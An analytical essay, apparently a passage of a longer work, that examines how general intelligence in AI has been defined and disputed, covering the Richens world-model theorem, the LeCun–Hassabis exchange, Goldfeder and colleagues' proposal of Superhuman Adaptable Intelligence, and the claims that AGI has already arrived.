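In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a sufficiently general agent must contain a world model, whether or not anyone built one into it. Their theorem concerns an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, which it fully observes and whose rules never change. The agent accepts goals that consist of up to n subgoals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can then work out the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

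$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a robot's grip on a cup succeeds 30% of the time. Someone asks the robot to try 100 times, aiming for either at most k successes or more than k, and to show by its first action which it has chosen. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome, so it aims for more than k successes when k is 10 and at most k when k is 50. It switches when k is close to 30, which gives an estimate of the probability that the grip succeeds. The formula limits the error to about 0.07 with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, and to about 0.007 with n = 10,000 and the same δ.

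Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent competent only at immediate, one-step goals need not contain such a model. The same is true of a specialist with a single goal, such as a robot that only avoids obstacles. The theorem counts against Brooks's approach as a way to build an agent that can pursue many long-term goals, because such an agent has to know how its world works, even if this knowledge is not explicit anywhere. The theorem does not require a separate component that predicts the future, and a language model could satisfy it with knowledge spread across its parameters.

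The theorem also implies that a more general agent must know more about its environment. MuZero can ignore whatever has no effect on the score of its one game, but an agent that must be ready for any goal in its environment has to model the cloud, since someone may ask it to wait until the cloud has passed. The household robot's knowledge would have to cover all 55 trillion of its state-action pairs, though the robot could store this compactly if most actions affect only a few facts, as they do in a kitchen. A broadly capable agent needs to be good only at the goals people actually have, which is a weaker condition than the theorem's and may allow it to ignore a great deal.

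## The dispute over generality as a goal, 2025 to 2026

Yann LeCun objected to the term AGI well before he argued about it with Demis Hassabis. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, he said that his group at Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records that he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised. The systems he wanted would still have many uses. They would learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory input, keep a consistent memory, and plan actions towards a goal.

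### The exchange of December 2025

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that people's sense that their intelligence is general is an illusion. According to The Decoder, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis defended generality as a capacity to learn anything computable, and Elon Musk sided with him.

LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely semantic, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He accepted that the brain is in theory as powerful as a Turing machine, but said it is very inefficient at most computational problems when time and memory are limited. He added that it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

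Both men could be right, because Hassabis was describing what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun was describing what it can do with the resources it has. Neither claim settles how many of the tasks people care about a brain can learn in a lifetime, even though LeCun's point about functions puts a number on human limits.

### Counting functions

LeCun had explained the argument in an older interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. The optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain can receive 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different inputs. Recognising a pattern means answering yes or no to each input, and every way of assigning the answers is a different function. The number of functions is therefore

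$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

Suppose that a brain has 10¹⁴ connections and that each can be described in 32 bits. Describing the whole brain then takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there are at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different brains. Specifying one function out of all the possible functions takes 2 to the power of 1,000,000 bits, or about 10 to the power of 301,030, so LeCun is right that brains cover almost none of them.

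The same is true of every finite machine. A chess program that takes up a gigabyte has only 8 × 10⁹ bits, so by this count it is more specialised than a brain. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would also cover a vanishingly small fraction. By this standard, every system anyone could build is specialised, so the count gives no reason to prefer one design to another.

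The count also weights all functions equally, as Wolpert's average does, although nearly all of them are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody needs. A system that covers a negligible share of the functions could still cover almost all of the problems that arise.

LeCun answers that people cannot imagine the tasks they are missing. He gives the example of a gas, which people describe by its pressure, volume and temperature, ignoring the position and speed of each molecule. The molecules' movements may have structure that people are not equipped to perceive. This is possible, but people have built instruments to detect radio waves and X-rays, which they cannot sense directly either. To show that human blind spots matter, someone would have to find valuable patterns that people cannot learn even with such instruments.

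### A scrambled optic nerve

In the same interview LeCun gave a better argument, using a thought experiment in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random order that stays the same for life. The brain would still receive all the information. But LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, and neighbouring points in a scene would now arrive far apart.

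This example, unlike the count of functions, distinguishes between learners. In a fully connected neural network, every unit in the first layer receives every input, so scrambling the inputs makes no difference to how well it learns. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, does much worse on scrambled pictures but usually does better on normal ones, which are the kind that occur in practice. The visual cortex seems to have a similar inductive bias, which does people little harm because nearby points in the world tend to belong to the same object.

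Experiments on animals suggest that the cortex is also quite flexible. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported that they had rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eye reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets learned to respond to lights as things they saw, although their vision was coarse. The experiment does not test LeCun's prediction directly, because the rewired fibres kept some of their usual order.

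### Chess and Moravec's paradox

LeCun and Hassabis both used chess as an example. LeCun said that people are terrible at it because they do not have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Two months later, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues made the same point about Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever. They wrote that he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

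Carlsen's losses to computers are good evidence against universal generality but weaker evidence about breadth, because a system can be competent at thousands of tasks without being the best at any of them. Carlsen could presumably learn to cook, which the programs that beat him cannot do. People's ability to learn chess counts in Hassabis's favour, because evolution did not prepare them for it.

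His example of the 747 is more complicated, because no single person could design and build one. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that human intelligence depends on a "collective brain", which accumulates knowledge over generations. On this view, aircraft are weak evidence of how much one brain can do, but stronger evidence of how much one kind of brain can learn, because the engineers, metalworkers and pilots all started with similar brains and then trained for different jobs.

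Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking, have been harder to automate than tasks people find difficult, such as playing chess. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that people are born to acquire the abilities that were critical for survival, which are not always the simplest. The paradox is a good reason to distrust people's sense of how difficult a task is. It also shows that human abilities are uneven, but uneven abilities can still cover a wide range of tasks.

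Their last example is echolocation, which many animals do much better than people. Some blind people have learned to detect objects by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, but they are far less precise than bats. The example supports both sides, because people can learn a skill that hardly anyone needs, but how well they do it depends on bodies and brains that evolved for other purposes.

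### A verdict on each definition

In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues turned these arguments into a case against AGI as the goal of AI research. They first sort the existing definitions into three groups. "Adaptive Generalists" emphasise efficient learning in open-ended environments, "Cognitive Mirrors" emphasise human mental abilities, and "Economic Engines" emphasise valuable work. They then reject every definition on their list for failing at least one of their tests of feasibility, consistency and assessability:

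| Definition | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | No finite system can do well in every computable environment |
| *Levels of AGI*: a wide range of tasks, at or above human level | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot support so much direct performance |
| *A Definition of AGI*: matching a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general, and the target is too narrow |
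| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Not consistent | It is limited to humans and leaves out physical tasks |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Not consistent | He calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not assessable, and not consistent | The set of tasks keeps growing, and covers only part of what is possible |

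(The paper lists OpenAI's definition twice, with a different verdict each time, and in one place wrongly credits it to *Levels of AGI*.)

No definition of general intelligence can pass these tests. The paper calls a definition infeasible if it covers every computable task and not really general if it covers fewer. But people often use "general" in a limited sense. A general hospital treats many kinds of illness but not every possible one, and people don't consider its name a contradiction. The verdicts of inconsistency are therefore objections to the word "general", at least where a definition states its scope.

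Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. In their view, the belief that humans are general has led researchers to aim to imitate humans, and this goal is too limited. This is a fair criticism of *A Definition of AGI*, since a system could score 100% on its tests without being able to do anything people can't.

The verdict on *Levels of AGI* is less fair. That paper ranks systems from "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", which means better than everyone. As Bakshi notes, it placed the leading language models of its time at Emerging, one level below "Competent". A Competent system only has to match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, including learning new skills. Finite resources may rule out a system that beats everyone at everything, but they do not obviously rule out a Competent one.

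An evaluator can assess whether a system meets OpenAI's definition by testing a random sample of tasks instead of every job. With 1,000 tasks, the estimated share on which the system outperforms people will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true share, whether the economy contains ten thousand tasks or ten billion. The sample has to be fair and up to date, which takes money and effort but is possible.

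### Finite energy and infinitely many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that unrestricted generality is infeasible. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, but it does not rule out a broad learner. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy E equally among n tasks, each task gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. A system that uses the same energy on a few tasks should therefore do better at them.

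The argument assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. But a child who has learned column addition can add any two numbers, so a few lessons cover infinitely many problems. The child then spends further effort only on the sums that somebody asks for.

The energy needed for training follows a similar pattern when tasks have something in common. Suppose that 1,000 tasks all depend on the same background knowledge, which takes 100 units of energy to learn, and that each task then takes 1 more unit. A single system can learn all of them with 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 units, while a thousand specialists trained from scratch would need 1,000 × 101 = 101,000. But a company that wants only one task can train one specialist with 101 units, less than a tenth of what the general system uses. The better choice depends on how much the tasks share and how many of them the user needs.

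The paper also draws on biology and economics. A generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them, and competition removes firms that perform too poorly. But natural selection and market competition can also favour generalists. Koalas eat little besides eucalyptus leaves, while rats eat almost anything and have spread over most of the world. In offices, personal computers replaced dedicated word processors because they could also do much else.

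### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it adapts. It can devote its resources to the skills it needs because it does not have to possess them all at once.

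If the learning method is general and the systems it produces are specialised, this is compatible with the paper's slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. On this reading, the disagreement with Hassabis is small, because he was defending the generality of an architecture that learns.

The paper recommends self-supervised learning, world models and a greater variety of architectures. It also blames the dominance of GPT-style models for slowing research, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* points out. LeCun has promoted these methods for years, but the paper's recommendations do not follow from its definition of SAI. The paper concedes that SAI does not require any particular architecture, so a language model that adapted quickly enough would qualify.

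SAI does not easily pass the three tests itself. Taken literally, it is infeasible, because people already do some tasks perfectly. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if both players avoid mistakes, so no system can outperform a person who has learned to avoid them. Read more charitably, SAI requires a system to match people on tasks where they cannot be beaten and exceed them on all others. This is still a higher standard for each task than *Levels of AGI* sets for most of its levels.

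Goldfeder and colleagues think they avoid the problem of feasibility by asking a system to adapt to tasks instead of performing them. This does save memory, but the No Free Lunch theorem is about learners, so it applies at least as much to a system that adapts as to one that performs. SAI escapes the theorem because it is restricted to tasks that people can do or find useful, and the human-centred definitions that the paper rejects have similar restrictions.

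SAI is more consistent because it is not defined as general. But the abstract covers anything important that humans can do, while the formal definition covers any task, so it is unclear whether an SAI must learn to outdo people at tasks like reciting a phone book backwards. The paper also leaves "utility" undefined and describes the choice of definition as largely irrelevant to its argument, but that choice determines which tasks outside the human range count. A treatment for a rare disease among poor people might rank near the bottom if utility means economic value, but near the top if a society voted on its priorities.

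Which of two systems adapts faster can depend on how their results are averaged. Suppose that one system learns a card game in 1 hour and a language in 100, while another takes 10 hours for the game and 20 for the language. The second is faster by the arithmetic mean, at 15 hours against 50.5. The first is faster by the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, at 10 hours against about 14. Without an agreed set of tasks and a way to combine the results, nobody can say which system is closer to the goal. Goldfeder and colleagues reject fixed lists of skills because the number of possible skills is unlimited, but an evaluator still has to choose tasks on which to measure speed. A random sample would also help here, but someone would first have to decide which tasks to sample from.

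Hours are also a poor unit, because a system can learn faster just by running on more computers. Chollet's definition, which the paper calls the most similar to its own, deals with this better. Leaving out some weights, he rates a learner that has reached a given level of skill by

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those in training. Priors are the relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. If two learners with priors of 2 master a task with a difficulty of 6, the one that needed 1 unit of experience scores 6/(2 + 1) = 2, and the one that needed 10 scores 6/(2 + 10) = 0.5. Chollet then averages the scores over the tasks in a stated scope. He defines these quantities by the length of the shortest program,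 which no one can calculate exactly, so his ARC tests only approximate the measure.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a claim to have built AGI is undefined until someone specifies how often each task comes up and what resources the system may use. The same applies to a claim to have built an SAI. This need not be a serious problem for either goal, since a developer can specify the task frequencies and the resource limits.

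The ability to quickly learn a wide range of the tasks that people do or value is already a form of breadth. SAI is therefore a demanding kind of breadth, since it requires superhuman performance on each task but does not require the skills in advance. It differs from most definitions of AGI by giving fast learning more weight than stored skill, and by letting a collection of specialists count as success. These differences would change what researchers measure and build, but they are much smaller than the paper's call to abandon generality suggests.

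### The claim that AGI has arrived

Some researchers think general intelligence is a coherent goal that developers have already reached. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft claimed to see "sparks" of it in GPT-4, because the model could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate since then has resembled psychologists' debate about general intelligence in people, but has largely ignored that earlier debate.

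In a 2026 article for *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson of the university explains that the four require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. They do not require a human way of thinking, or perfection or mastery of everything, which no person has. Nor do they require a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

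Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence, and hold that leading models have reached the first two:

1. Conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.
2. Expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and solutions to problems at doctoral level in several fields.
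3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries. Few people achieve this, so Chen and colleagues do not require it.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks is not evidence of general intelligence. Developers can train a model on the tests or on similar material, and it may then fail when conditions change slightly. They add that the same behaviour can have different causes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs that contained people succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but no one infers that they could reason abstractly. When language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often agreed with people, but were confident where people hesitated for lack of evidence.

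The point about confidence matters because it would affect what happens in unfamiliar cases. The general point about causes is weaker, because people also judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, and an evaluator can test how a model performs under new conditions without knowing how it works inside. Some of the evidence has also dated quickly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models struggle with long tasks, but METR's time horizons had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026.

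They also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI has historically meant, citing Legg and Hutter's definition, but that definition is of universal intelligence. Legg and Goertzel defined AGI itself as human-level performance on cognitive tasks, which is close to what Chen and colleagues use.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines a typical argument that models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many individual tasks. The conclusion can follow if AGI means performance on a broad enough set of tasks, but not if it means matching that adult's full range of abilities, as *A Definition of AGI* requires. On that paper's test, GPT-5 got full marks in 2025 for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. A new employee who remembered nothing from the previous day would struggle in most jobs, however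 good they were at mathematics.

People in the industry use equally varied standards. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said in 2026 that AGI had arrived, but by AGI he meant only an AI agent that could create a briefly successful app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman thought he was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. Hassabis said at Davos in January that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

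Standards for what counts as AGI change over time. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, said in remarks reported by The Decoder in May that he would probably have called the current models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier. He thought that they still could not learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues therefore have a strong case if breadth means competence in as many fields as an educated person has, but a weaker one if breadth includes an ordinary person's ability to keep learning at work.

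*Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) takes the opposite position, defending the thesis of Landgrebe and Smith's book that AGI is impossible. It rejects two kinds of objection. The first cites benchmark scores, which the paper says recent audits have undermined. The second cites theorems that neural networks can approximate a very wide class of functions, and the principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. These results do fall short of proving that people can build AGI, because they give no method for finding the right network or program and no estimate of how large it would have to be. But the failure of these arguments does not show that AGI is impossible.

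### Other reasons to drop the goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would give up AGI as a goal even if someone could define it well and build it. In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), they argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. They also worry about "generality debt", which builds up when researchers rely on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. They recommend choosing many specific goals and involving a wider range of people in the choice.

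A hospital, for example, could aim to read scans faster without missing more tumours. Its staff could measure progress without discussing whether the system is generally intelligent. But people who pursue specific goals may neglect methods that are useful for many purposes. No hospital asked for a program that predicts the next word of any text, but models trained this way now help with medical questions. Researchers can fund such methods because they are useful, without making AGI the target.
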